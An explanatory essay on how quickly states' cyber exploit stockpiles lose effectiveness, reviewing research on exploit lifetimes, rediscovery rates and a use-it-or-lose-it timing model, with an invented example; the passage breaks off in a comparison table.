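# How Quickly Cyber Arsenals Expire, and How AI Capabilities Differ

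## What an exploit is and how it stops working

States break into one another's computers to steal information, to prepare for sabotage and occasionally to carry it out. Many of these operations depend on software mistakes that nobody has fixed yet. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and their suppliers search for these mistakes, write code that takes advantage of them, and keep some of that code for later. Journalists and scholars often call this stock a cyber arsenal.

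Unlike most weapons, an exploit in a cyber arsenal can stop working without its owner doing anything or even finding out. Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens. The speed matters for any agreement that would limit the number of cyber weapons. It also makes a useful comparison with advanced AI systems, which keep working after a rival learns about them, but which a rival can copy.

### The basic terms

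In an invented example, a company called Norwell sells DocketBox, a program that government offices use to receive documents from the public. Eastland's transport ministry runs it. A Norwell programmer forgot to make DocketBox properly check the titles of incoming documents, so a document with a specially built title can make the program run the sender's instructions. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what it should not. The specially built document is an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability.

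An exploit only gets the attacker into a system. The software that then stays there and copies files is called an implant. Ablon and Bogart (2017) draw this distinction in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and only some vulnerabilities are useful to an attacker.

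The flaw is a zero-day until Norwell publishes a fix (a patch), whether or not Norwell knows about it. The term also refers to an exploit that relies on such a flaw. Once the patch is out, the flaw becomes an n-day. The public then knows about it, but attackers can still exploit it on any system whose owner has not installed the patch.

In practice, people use the term "zero-day" more loosely than this. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that helps researchers and vendors handle reports of flaws, lists competing meanings of "zero-day vulnerability": a flaw the vendor has not heard of, one the public hears of before the vendor does, or one the public hears of before a fix exists. Google's threat analysts use a narrower definition. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count only flaws that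 attackers used before a patch was available, and they found 90 for 2025. That definition excludes an unused exploit in an agency's stockpile, so the count is a poor measure of the size of anyone's arsenal.

An attacker often needs more than one exploit. If DocketBox runs in a sealed-off compartment of the ministry's server, the attacker needs a second exploit, against the operating system, to get out of the compartment. The two exploits form an exploit chain, which fails if either one fails. Real chains can be longer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for attacking iPhones that contained 23 exploits arranged into five full chains. Its owner could be said to hold 23 weapons, five or one, depending on whether we count exploits, chains or kits.

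### From discovery to patch

Suppose the intelligence agency of Westland, Eastland's rival, finds the DocketBox flaw. Its engineers first write a proof of concept, a rough version that shows the flaw is usable in at least one case. Then they extend it to the versions and settings of DocketBox they expect to find. Ablon and Bogart report that some developers list every combination in a spreadsheet and test each about 1,000 times. The developers run these tests in a laboratory, so they still cannot be sure the exploit will work on the real target.

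After finding a usable flaw, developers usually need little time to build a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to an anonymous research group they call BUSBY, whose products states use. The median development time was 22 days, though one exploit took 955. About 14 percent of the entries in their data never got past the proof of concept.

The next stage is storage, which a private firm may handle instead of the state. Private firms sell exploits to governments or lease them, typically for about two years. Some buyers have internal rules that cap how many vulnerabilities they may hold for a given system, so they pay the developer to keep an exploit until they want it. States could probably evade a numerical cap in a treaty the same way. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits never leave storage; another said that 99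 percent go to customers.

Westland may eventually send its document to the ministry, or an independent researcher may find the flaw first and start the process that CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out. The researcher reports the flaw to Norwell, which confirms it, ranks it against other reports, writes and tests a patch, and tells the public. The last phase is deployment, when the work passes to the ministry, which has to install the patch.

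### The ways an exploit stops working

The researcher's report is an example of a collision, the independent discovery of the same vulnerability by a second party. A collision ends Westland's advantage only if the second party tells someone who will fix the flaw. If the second party is a third country's spy agency, it will probably keep the flaw secret, and then two agencies will hold the same exploit.

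Westland can also lose the exploit by using it. For that to happen, the target has to notice the attack, work out which flaw the attacker used, and get a patch written, tested, distributed and installed, according to Hall and Rowe (2018) in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Targets notice sabotage that halts a whole system sooner than they notice quiet spying. The process speeds up once anyone has evidence of an attack. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats any agreed period of secrecy as effectively over at that point and advises everyone involved to be ready to go public immediately.

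Leaks can also cause exploits to stop working. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing material that included at least eight protected exploit components and selling it to a Russian broker, according to the US Justice Department. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison, CyberScoop reported. Stolen exploits can keep working, since the thief wants them to, until the vendor finds out about the flaws and fixes them. Sometimes the exploits' owner tells the vendor. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had probably come from the US National Security Agency. The agency had already warned Microsoft, which patched the flaws before the tools appeared, according to Washington Post reporting cited by the technology news site Motherboard.

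A state may also disclose a flaw that hasn't leaked, because its own ministries run DocketBox too. The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Private holders occasionally disclose flaws as well. BUSBY gave up eight of its 207 exploits, some because its researchers thought someone else was about to find the flaw, and others for teaching or marketing.

Some exploits end by accident. A Norwell programmer rewrites the part of DocketBox that handles titles, perhaps to make it faster, and the flaw disappears without anyone having known it was there. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, estimated how often this might happen by tracking which lines of code survive from one release of a program to the next. The share of lines changed after *n* releases roughly follows

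P = A(1 − e^(−rn))

where A is the share that programmers will ever change and r sets how quickly they get to it. For the main C++ code of the Firefox browser, A was about 78 percent and r about 0.037. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3 percent of lines changed in an early release, with fewer in each release after that. So a flaw that has already survived many releases is likelier to survive the next, and on this fit about a fifth of the lines would never change at all. It is a rough guide, since an edit can leave a flaw in place.

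Westland's exploit can fail even while the flaw remains. The maker of the operating system may add a mitigation, which is a built-in defence that makes a whole class of vulnerabilities harder to exploit. Ablon and Bogart suspect that mitigations introduced from 2011 onwards explain why the flaws BUSBY found in 2010 fared worse than those of any other year. The ministry may also replace DocketBox with a cheaper product, in which case Westland loses its way into the ministry, though the exploit still works against every other DocketBox customer.

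BUSBY's 207 exploits give a partial picture of how common each of these causes is. Outsiders had found and published the flaws behind 75 of them, and code revisions had removed the flaws behind another 21 from current versions. Yet the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed blamed most of their losses on changes to code and said rediscovery by outside researchers was less common. None could name an exploit lost through a customer's use or a leak. The two accounts may overlap, because a programmer revising code can notice a flaw and report it. The developers also have little basis for judging losses through use, since customers do not tell them what happens to an exploit after the sale.

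### The secret and the effect

An exploit's secrecy ends when the vendor and the public learn about the flaw, but the exploit may keep working until the system the attacker cares about is no longer vulnerable to it. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* has separate entries for when the vendor becomes aware of the flaw, when the public does, when a fix is ready and when someone has deployed it.

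Suppose Westland finds the DocketBox flaw in March of year one. In September of year three, Norwell announces the flaw and releases a patch, which the ministry installs the following February. The exploit lifetime, which runs from private discovery to public disclosure, is 30 months. The patch lag, which runs from the patch's release to its installation, is five months. Westland could therefore use the flaw against the ministry for 35 months after finding it, unless other defences blocked it during the last five.

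An exploit can also stop working before the flaw it uses becomes known. If a routine update had removed the flaw in year two, the exploit would have failed on the ministry's server even though the flaw was still secret.

| What happens | Is the secret out? | When does the exploit stop working on the ministry? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher reports the flaw to Norwell | Yes, once Norwell announces it | When the ministry installs the patch |
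| The ministry detects an attack and traces the flaw | Yes | When the ministry blocks the attack or installs a patch |
| A thief sells the exploit to another state | Only to the buyer | It keeps working until someone warns Norwell and the ministry patches |
| Westland discloses the flaw | Yes | When the ministry installs the patch |
| A code revision removes the flaw by accident | No | When the ministry installs the new version |
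| A new mitigation blocks the exploit | No | When the ministry's system has the mitigation, unless Westland finds a way round it |
| The ministry replaces DocketBox | No | At once |

Writers disagree about how long cyber arsenals last largely because they have different endings in mind from among these. Ablon and Bogart count an exploit as dead once an outsider has found and published its flaw, whether or not a patch exists. Hall and Rowe object that this leaves out the time it takes to patch, during which the exploit can still work. That time can be long. Apple fixed one of the flaws used by the iPhone kit in January 2024, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals still using the exploit for it at the end of 2025. The exploit still worked on phones whose owners had not updated, though not on the latest iPhone software.

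Some systems are never patched because the vendor has gone out of business or dropped the product, or because the owner has decided never to install the fix. CERT/CC calls the flaws in these systems "forever day" vulnerabilities. Thirteen of BUSBY's exploits relied on flaws in products that their vendors no longer maintained.

### Why a missile is different

Suppose Westland also keeps missiles. They would still work if a third country built the same missile, a spy stole the blueprints, or a newspaper published them. Missiles age, and an enemy can build better defences against them, but these changes are slow, and Westland can inspect its own stock.

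An exploit depends on a mistake in a product that belongs to someone else. Norwell can correct the mistake without knowing about Westland's exploit, and the exploit then stops working for every country that holds it, on every system that installs the patch. If several of Westland's chains rely on the DocketBox flaw, one patch breaks them all. In *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, a paper for a European network of disarmament think tanks, Benincasa (2026) says this loss of value, regardless of the holder's intent, is arguably the most important difference from conventional arms. Exploits are also easier to copy. Motherboard pointed out that a user can instantly send exploit code to someone else as a text file.

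This is a problem for an arms agreement that limits the number of weapons. Suppose Westland and Eastland agree to hold no more than 100 missiles each, and Westland declares 94 in January. Inspectors count 94 and come back a year later. In between, the number changes only if Westland builds missiles or gets rid of some, which takes factories, transport and time, so the January figure is still a fair guide in June.

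If the 94 are exploits instead, some will have stopped working by June because of decisions at Norwell and companies like it, and Westland's engineers will have built others in a few weeks each. The total might still be 94, but with different exploits, or it might have fallen to 80 without Westland giving up any on purpose. Westland itself may not know the total. Ablon and Bogart had access to BUSBY's own files and developers, and after extensive searches they still could not determine the status of 24 of the 207 exploits. Benincasa notes that arms control developed around capabilities that are observable and comparatively stable over time. Even if inspectors could solve the separate and harder problem of seeing every exploit Westland holds, their count would be accurate only for the day they made it.

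## The view that cyber arsenals are transitory

In this debate, "cyberweapon" usually means an exploit together with the software that does the damage. Hall and Rowe write that most writers describe cyberweapons as either "single-use" or "perishable", and point out that these are different claims. A single-use weapon stops working because using it reveals the flaw, which someone then patches. A perishable weapon loses its effect even if its owner never uses it. Westland could lose its DocketBox exploit either way.

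The case for calling cyber arsenals transitory is strongest when it combines the two claims. If using an exploit destroys it, its owner will want to save it for something important, but can't save it for long if it also expires unused. A state then has to keep replacing its stock, and it has a reason to attack earlier than it would with a weapon that lasts.

### A difference in degree and in kind

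Max Smeets argued that cyber arsenals are transitory in *A Matter of Time* (2018), a prize-winning article in the Journal of Strategic Studies. He uses "transitory" to mean that an attacker can get into a computer system and cause harm there only for a limited time. Under this definition, a state loses its weapon when it can no longer get into the target, even if the exploit still works elsewhere.

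Every weapon ages, but Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ in both degree and kind. They differ in degree because they stay useful for less time. The difference in kind is clearest in military budgets, which Smeets discussed in *#ScholarSunday with Max Smeets*, an interview on the website of CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Planners usually model the ageing of a conventional weapon as a gradual decline, so they can forecast when to replace it and what that will cost. An exploit's usefulness drops rapidly once someone discovers it, and planners can't predict that date when they set a budget.

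Smeets compared exploits with food. Someone with a piece of salmon that will spoil tomorrow will probably eat it today. But we know roughly how long salmon keeps, and we don't have a good sense of how long an exploit will work or what shortens that time. Westland knows that its exploit will stop working at some point, but has to decide what to do with it without knowing when.

Smeets also described the life cycle of a cyberweapon as six dates, which Hall (2017) reproduces in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*. The first is when the flaw enters the code, and the last is when the vendor releases a patch. The weapon can work at any time between those two dates. The attacker normally chooses only the date of the first attack, and the other dates depend on the vendor, other researchers and luck.

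Benincasa stresses that this lack of control distinguishes cyber arsenals from conventional arms. He describes vulnerabilities as perishable knowledge, whose value depends on how few people have it. A state therefore gains less from accumulating vulnerabilities than from choosing which ones to keep secret.

Benincasa's account also limits the argument to one part of a state's offensive capability. Drawing on Smeets's later work, he divides that capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Norwell's patch makes one of Westland's exploits useless, but Westland still has the engineers who built it, the network they attack from and the files they keep on their targets. The stock of exploits expires quickly, but a state that loses much of it can still be a formidable attacker a few months later.

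### Why some cyberweapons last longer than others

Smeets argued that cyberweapons expire at different speeds. In six propositions, *A Matter of Time* attributes the differences to the type of vulnerability, the attacker's access to the target, the payload (the part of the weapon that does the intended work, such as copying files or wrecking a machine), and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

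The type of vulnerability matters because some flaws are harder to fix than others. Hall and Rowe describe a group of Windows flaws, some of them reported in 2000, that Microsoft said it could not fix without breaking compatibility between Windows versions. An exploit for such a flaw can keep working for years after the flaw becomes public. By contrast, Norwell might need only an afternoon to correct a missing check in DocketBox.

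Access matters because some ways into a system can work more than once. An attacker who gets in by deceiving employees can deceive them again, since people keep opening suspicious messages despite repeated warnings. Hall and Rowe also discuss tampering with hardware before the target buys it. This can give an attacker a foothold that is hard to find, but the foothold is also hard to set up and to replace if the target finds it.

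The payload matters because sabotage prompts people to look for the flaw sooner than spying does. In Hall's summary of Smeets, the number of targets also matters, and having more of them can either shorten or lengthen a weapon's useful life. If Westland attacks 500 DocketBox customers instead of one, somebody is more likely to notice quickly, but it is also more likely that some will be slow to install the patch.

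The attacker's skill matters because a careful attacker leaves less evidence for investigators. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) note in *Timing of cyber conflict* that the same means of attack will survive for less time against a well-protected target that keeps up with its patches. An exploit therefore has no single lifespan. Westland's exploit might last a month against the transport ministry and three years against a provincial library that runs the same program.

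### What short lives would mean for states

Smeets concludes that the transitory nature of cyberweapons benefits great powers. A state that keeps losing exploits needs researchers and money to replace them, and large states have more of both. A companion article, *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets 2018), distinguishes attacks on an enemy's forces from attacks on its vital assets, such as the power supply. A state that wants to answer an enemy's military moves by attacking its forces has to prepare a capability for each area where fighting might begin and work constantly to keep all of them effective, whereas it can use the same attack on a power grid wherever the enemy strikes. Battlefield cyberweapons may therefore cost more in total than those aimed at vital assets, even though each one may cost less.

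Expiry may not favor great powers, though, because it also destroys the results of their earlier spending. If most exploits from the past ten years no longer work, a rival that starts ten years late doesn't have to match those discoveries. It still has to match the current rate of discovery, which is probably harder.

Smeets also argues that short lives change states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations. Suppose Westland gives the DocketBox exploit to an ally. If the ally uses it carelessly and Norwell patches the flaw, Westland loses the exploit too, so it has a reason not to share it. But if Westland expects to lose the exploit soon anyway, it gives up little by sharing, and the ally might have a use for it this month.

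Smeets recommends more flexible budgets and hiring procedures so that a government can respond to a sudden loss of capability. If one patch breaks a third of Westland's exploit chains in March, funding that arrives the following year comes too late.

Finally, he concludes more tentatively that the way cyberweapons lose their value over time may help explain why states have used them much less than spying tools. This is consistent with the idea that owners should hurry to use an exploit before it expires, as long as we separate the risk of using an exploit from the risk of waiting.

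### The pressure to use an exploit before it is lost

Axelrod and Iliev modeled this decision by adapting Axelrod's 1979 model of when to spring a surprise. A government with a double agent has the same problem. It wants to save the agent's big deception for an important moment, but if it waits too long, the enemy may catch the agent.

In the model, Westland learns each year how much it would gain from using its exploit now. Axelrod and Iliev call this gain the stakes. Westland knows how often high and low stakes tend to occur but not when they will. It picks a threshold and attacks whenever the stakes reach it. The model uses these quantities:

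- S, or stealth, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if Westland uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the chance that it will still work next year if Westland waits.
- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which Westland attacks.
- p is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G is their average when they do.

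Let V be the total value of owning the exploit. In a year when the stakes reach T, Westland gains G on average and has a chance S of still owning a working exploit next year. In any other year it gains nothing and has a chance P of still owning one. So

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + wp(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a fair die, so the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. For Westland, a 1 might be a quiet year and a 6 a war with Eastland. This example uses w = 0.9 and S = 0.3. That value of S is plausible because Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that zero-day attacks last an average of 312 days. If attacks end at a constant rate, about 31 percent of them would last a full year.

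Suppose P is 0.8 and Westland attacks on a roll of 4 or more. Then p is 1/2, G is 5, and V is 2.5 / 0.505, or 4.95. If it instead attacks on a 3 or more, p is 2/3, G is 4.5, and V rises to 5.17, so Westland does better with the lower threshold. The table gives V for every threshold at three levels of persistence, with the best choice at each level in bold.

| Threshold T | P = 0.98 | P = 0.8 | P = 0.5 |
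|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 | 5.31 | 5.09 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 5.70 | **5.17** | 4.48 |
| 4 | **5.90** | 4.95 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 5.69 | 4.26 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 4.55 | 2.82 | 1.72 |

Westland should hold out for a 4 if the exploit is almost certain to survive another year, but should attack at once, whatever the stakes, if the chance of survival is only half. With those odds, holding out for a 6 would mean losing the exploit unused about 71 percent of the time. These numbers illustrate the use-it-or-lose-it argument that the faster exploits expire, the lower the stakes at which it makes sense to use one.

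This is because waiting is only worthwhile if it protects future value that an attack would put at risk. Attacking today yields today's stakes plus wSV, and waiting yields wPV. Westland should therefore attack when the stakes are greater than w(P − S)V, the value at risk. This threshold is about 3.6 when P is 0.98, 2.3 when P is 0.8 and 0.9 when P is 0.5.

Stealth and persistence both make an exploit more valuable, but stealth favors using it sooner and persistence favors waiting. With P at 0.8, raising S from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who expects to keep the exploit after using it has little reason to save it. This could explain the pattern Smeets noticed. Spying often goes undetected, so a state can spy in an ordinary year, but sabotage is usually detected, so a state has more reason to save an exploit meant for sabotage until a crisis, provided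 the exploit is likely to last that long.

### How strong the pressure is in practice

With stakes set by a die, a crisis is only six times as important as a quiet year. Axelrod and Iliev think the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, so they suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead. With those stakes, and w and S as before, Westland should ignore the two lowest rolls even when P is only 0.5, and should wait for one of the two highest when P is 0.8. Quick expiry still lowers the threshold, but a state that cares mainly about rare crises may be right to let many exploits expire unused.

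Much therefore depends on the real value of P, and the evidence that Axelrod and Iliev cite does not suggest that it is low. Over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which would put P close to 1. That estimate is too high because it leaves out flaws that programmers remove by accident and exploits that mitigations block. But Ablon and Bogart's average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years would still put P at about 0.87 if the risk of loss is constant, and the best threshold on the ordinary die would then be 3.

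Persistence is lower for an attack that needs several exploits. If it needs four, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving the year, the chance that all four survive is about 41 percent. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, used four zero-day exploits. Axelrod and Iliev infer that it had low persistence, good stealth and high stakes, since its makers wanted to delay Iran before it could build a nuclear weapon. All three favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The worm went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

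The model fits Axelrod and Iliev's other cases loosely. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Iran used a weapon with so little stealth because the stakes were high, since it wanted to show that it would not stay passive after Stuxnet. China spied routinely when the stakes were moderate, and they suppose that it expected either to lose its exploits soon or that careless targets would not notice.

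Outsiders can't measure S, P or the stakes as an attacker saw them, so they can make almost any decision look sensible by choosing suitable values. Axelrod and Iliev judged only one case a mistake, and it did not involve computers. In 2010 China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, cut them off during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importers then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have waited for a more important dispute.

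The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. Axelrod and Iliev reason that when more people search for flaws, collisions become more common, so persistence falls. Owners then use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes. Exploits also become cheaper, because the supply grows and buyers can expect each one to stay usable for less time.

A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that find vulnerabilities. It also gives reasons why owners might not rush to use their stockpiles. High-value uses may be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting still makes sense, as in the version of the die with stakes up to 32. Owners who expect to have such AI tools themselves may also value their current stock less, and so feel less urgency about using it.

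### Whether using an exploit destroys it

The argument so far assumes that an attack puts the exploit at considerable risk. One objection is that many exploits survive use. Westland keeps its exploit if the ministry never notices the attack, and even a target that does notice needs time to find the flaw and get it fixed. Hall reports research by Bilge and Dumitras in which zero-day attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before discovery, with an average of 312 days. Their data covered 11 million computers but only 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The average may also be too low because it excludes attacks that remain undiscovered.

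An attacker can exploit this delay. Hall notes that victims often keep an attack secret from everyone except a few investigators, who may not communicate well with one another. Westland could therefore attack several ministries, at once or one after another, before any warning reaches them all.

Hall and Rowe also ask how a state might design a weapon to survive use. They borrow a formula for survivability from the study of combat aircraft. For a cyberweapon, it is 1 minus the product of roughly two probabilities: the chance that the defender detects the weapon and the chance that detection puts an end to it. If each is 50 percent, the weapon survives 75 percent of the time. Halving either one raises that to 87.5 percent. A designer can make detection less likely by making sabotage look like an ordinary breakdown, and can make detection less likely to end the weapon by giving it several independent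 ways of working, so that finding one does not stop the rest.

However, Hall and Rowe conclude that reuse will always be difficult. Criminals can rely on the many people who neglect their updates, but a military operation needs to work against a particular target at a particular time, and that target may keep its software updated. Concealment also limits what an attack can achieve, because victims look harder for the cause when the effect is more dramatic. And if Eastland believes that a faulty switch stopped its trains, Westland has delayed some trains but has not put any pressure on Eastland's government.

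Hall and Rowe's work is a good reason to reject the claim that every cyberweapon is single-use, but a much weaker reason to reject the claim that cyberweapons are perishable. Careful design can raise S, but Westland can do little about P, because a researcher may report the DocketBox flaw however well Westland hides its attacks. Hall and Rowe accept that even a well-designed reusable weapon may suddenly become obsolete. They therefore advise planners to compare the risk of losing a weapon through use with the risk of losing it in storage, which is the comparison Axelrod and Iliev make between S and P. Hall and Rowe add that a state does not, in principle, need a large stockpile of highly reusable weapons.

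## The view that exploits last long enough to stockpile

If exploits usually survive for years, a state can stockpile them and expect most to work in a crisis. The main evidence for this view comes from Ablon and Bogart, who studied BUSBY's 207 exploits and put the average exploit lifetime at 6.9 years. Other researchers have reported shorter figures, one of about ten months and another of about nine days. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured lifetimes between different start and end events and could see different flaws.

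### How Ablon and Bogart arrived at 6.9 years

Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states, and Ablon and Bogart regard the collection as fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. It includes exploits for products from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55) and Linux (39). Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Most of these were probably still working, so including them would have raised the average lifespan slightly.

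Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documents. They recorded when BUSBY found each flaw and decided it was worth exploiting, and when the exploit first worked reliably. For each flaw, they also spent 30 to 45 minutes searching databases, mailing lists and the web for signs that an outsider had published it. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug.

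Many of the flaws were still secret when data collection ended in March 2016, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Averaging only the lifetimes that had ended would leave out the longest-lived exploits. Ablon and Bogart instead used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients outlive a study. If BUSBY found a flaw two years before the cut-off and it was still secret at the cut-off, the method counts it as a survivor up to the age of two and then drops it from the calculation.

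Using the 127 exploits for which they had the necessary dates, the analysts estimated that a quarter of exploits become public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three-quarters within 9.53 years.

The average needed a further assumption, because some exploits had outlived the study and nobody knew when they would end. Ablon and Bogart assumed that the risk of exposure is the same every year, which gives

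S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the share of exploits still secret after t years and λ is the loss rate. The average lifetime is then 1/λ, and the best estimate of it is the total time observed divided by the number of exploits lost. They had dates for 63 losses, so an average of 6.9 years implies about 435 years of observation across the 127 exploits. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

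In this model, an exploit that is still secret is expected to stay secret for another 6.9 years, whether it was found yesterday or five years ago. If Westland held 100 exploits, it could predict roughly how many would become public in a year, but not which ones. This is consistent with Smeets's point that planners can't schedule a replacement for any particular exploit, though the lifetimes are much longer than "transitory" suggests.

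The model fits the data least well for young exploits. It predicts that a quarter of exploits become public within two years, but in the data this took only a year and a half. Young exploits therefore became public at a rate of about 17 percent a year, compared with about 13 percent under the model.

### What the average leaves out

Ablon and Bogart measured how long the flaws stayed secret, excluding the 21 that code revisions had removed from current versions. If the developers they interviewed were right that code changes cause most losses, the typical exploit stops working against up-to-date software well before 6.9 years.

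They also had to exclude seven exploits that BUSBY had built on flaws bought from outsiders, because they did not know when the sellers had found the flaws. All seven had become public, after an average of 521 days. BUSBY had bought only nine such flaws, and code revisions had removed the other two. Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a state that buys most of its exploits should be wary of relying on an average based on flaws that BUSBY found itself.

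Ablon and Bogart also couldn't tell in advance which exploits would last. Exploits for open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average, and those for closed-source software lasted 6.9. Remote exploits averaged 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 for those that need prior access to the machine. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a real one. A state therefore can't stockpile only the long-lived kinds.

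### The collision rate

Ablon and Bogart also estimated what share of a stockpile outsiders find in a given period. In the procedure described in their conference slides, the owner checks at the end of each year which flaws have become public, discards those and keeps the rest. The collision rate is the median share discarded, which was about 5.7 percent a year. It was 0.87 percent with a check every 90 days and 40 percent with a single check after 14 years.

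The annual rate looks too low compared with the 13 percent a year that the average lifetime implies. This is probably partly because the collision calculation included exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those that code revisions had removed. New exploits also joined the stock partway through a year, so they had less time to be lost that year.

It also matters that the 5.7 percent figure is a median, which gives no extra weight to very bad years. The annual rates had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, larger than the median. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day periods, the median was zero, even though some exploits did become public. Someone planning a stockpile would want to know the average loss and how much could be lost in a bad year, and the median is a poor guide to either.

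Even a 13 percent loss would leave most of a stockpile intact after a year. Ablon and Bogart conclude that an owner needs only a few spare exploits for each product. They advise against long-range plans that depend on one particular exploit, but plans that can use any exploit for the same product can extend further. One development team told them that outsiders found one of its flaws less than once a year. Another said it would prefer its exploits to expire after about 18 months so that customers would need new ones.

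Owners can also replace lost exploits quickly if they have another flaw ready. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build an exploit, finishing 71 percent within a month and almost a third within a week. These times don't include finding a usable flaw, which generally takes longer.

### Rediscovery among public researchers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more collisions. It examined 2,679 flaws reported in four open-source projects and counted how often a second party independently reported the same flaw. Most of the data included only flaws in the two highest severity classes.

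| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures from October 2017. The July version had counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing system generated and others that one person had submitted twice. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that mistake and a second one in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had applied their rates to an outside estimate that the National Security Agency (NSA) held 50 to 250 flaws, and had presented the result as a finding rather than a thought experiment.

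Even after the corrections, the estimates of rediscovery differ widely. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, while Ablon and Bogart found a rediscovery rate of less than 1 percent over a similar period.

The two teams' results differ partly because they compared different groups of people. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two parties had both reported, often after searching the same popular program with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group's flaws with everything the public had found. Private developers may look in different places, and they have reason to prefer flaws that are hard to find. Data that Herr and colleagues received from the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd suggest that serious flaws are rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd's researchers rediscovered 16.9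 percent of flaws in the top severity class, compared with 28.1 percent in the next class down.

The public data miss some collisions, in which different people independently find the same flaw, and may wrongly include others. People have little reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has published a patch, so Herr and colleagues could see only the collisions that happened before then. They also could not see anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Some discoveries they counted as independent may not have been, because researchers follow one another's work and converge on programs where someone has just found a flaw.

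Neither team measured how often two spy agencies find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries as a substitute, which they said rests on a weak assumption. Rival agencies might find the same flaws more often than these figures suggest, because they want access to similar systems, or less often, because an agency with a few exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, someone else had already found and used one, which the vendor had then patched. This is limited evidence, because nobody outside the NSA knows how typical those five were of its stock.

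### Studies that start with an attack

Other researchers have studied flaws that attackers used and found much shorter times. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) started with publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched download records for any of those files that had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The median attack lasted about eight months, compared with the average of 312 days that Hall reported.

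Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju combined three collections of publicly documented attacks, covering 937 flaws, in *Zero Day Attacks* (2026). They report a median "zero-day window" of 9 days and a mean of 34.2, with a range from 1 to 834 days. They do not define the window clearly, but they derive it from patch dates, so it probably runs from when defenders discover a flaw to when the vendor releases a patch. If so, it measures how quickly vendors respond.

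Their figures also need some caution. They write that vendors patched 47.7 percent of the flaws within seven days, but the count they give, 63 out of 344, is about 18 percent. In one of the collections, 71.3 percent of the flaws had a patch on the same day. That is plausible as a measure of vendors' response times, since a vendor often announces a flaw and its patch together, but it doesn't measure how long an attacker had known about the flaw.

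All these figures could describe the same exploit. Westland found the DocketBox flaw in March of year one, and Norwell announced it and released a patch in September of year three. Suppose Westland first used the exploit in January of year three, and an investigator at the ministry traced the attack to the flaw nine days before the patch came out. Ablon and Bogart would record a lifetime of 30 months, Bilge and Dumitras would record an attack of eight months, and Jibunoh and colleagues would probably record a window of nine days.

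| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | An outsider publishes it | Mean of 6.9 years |
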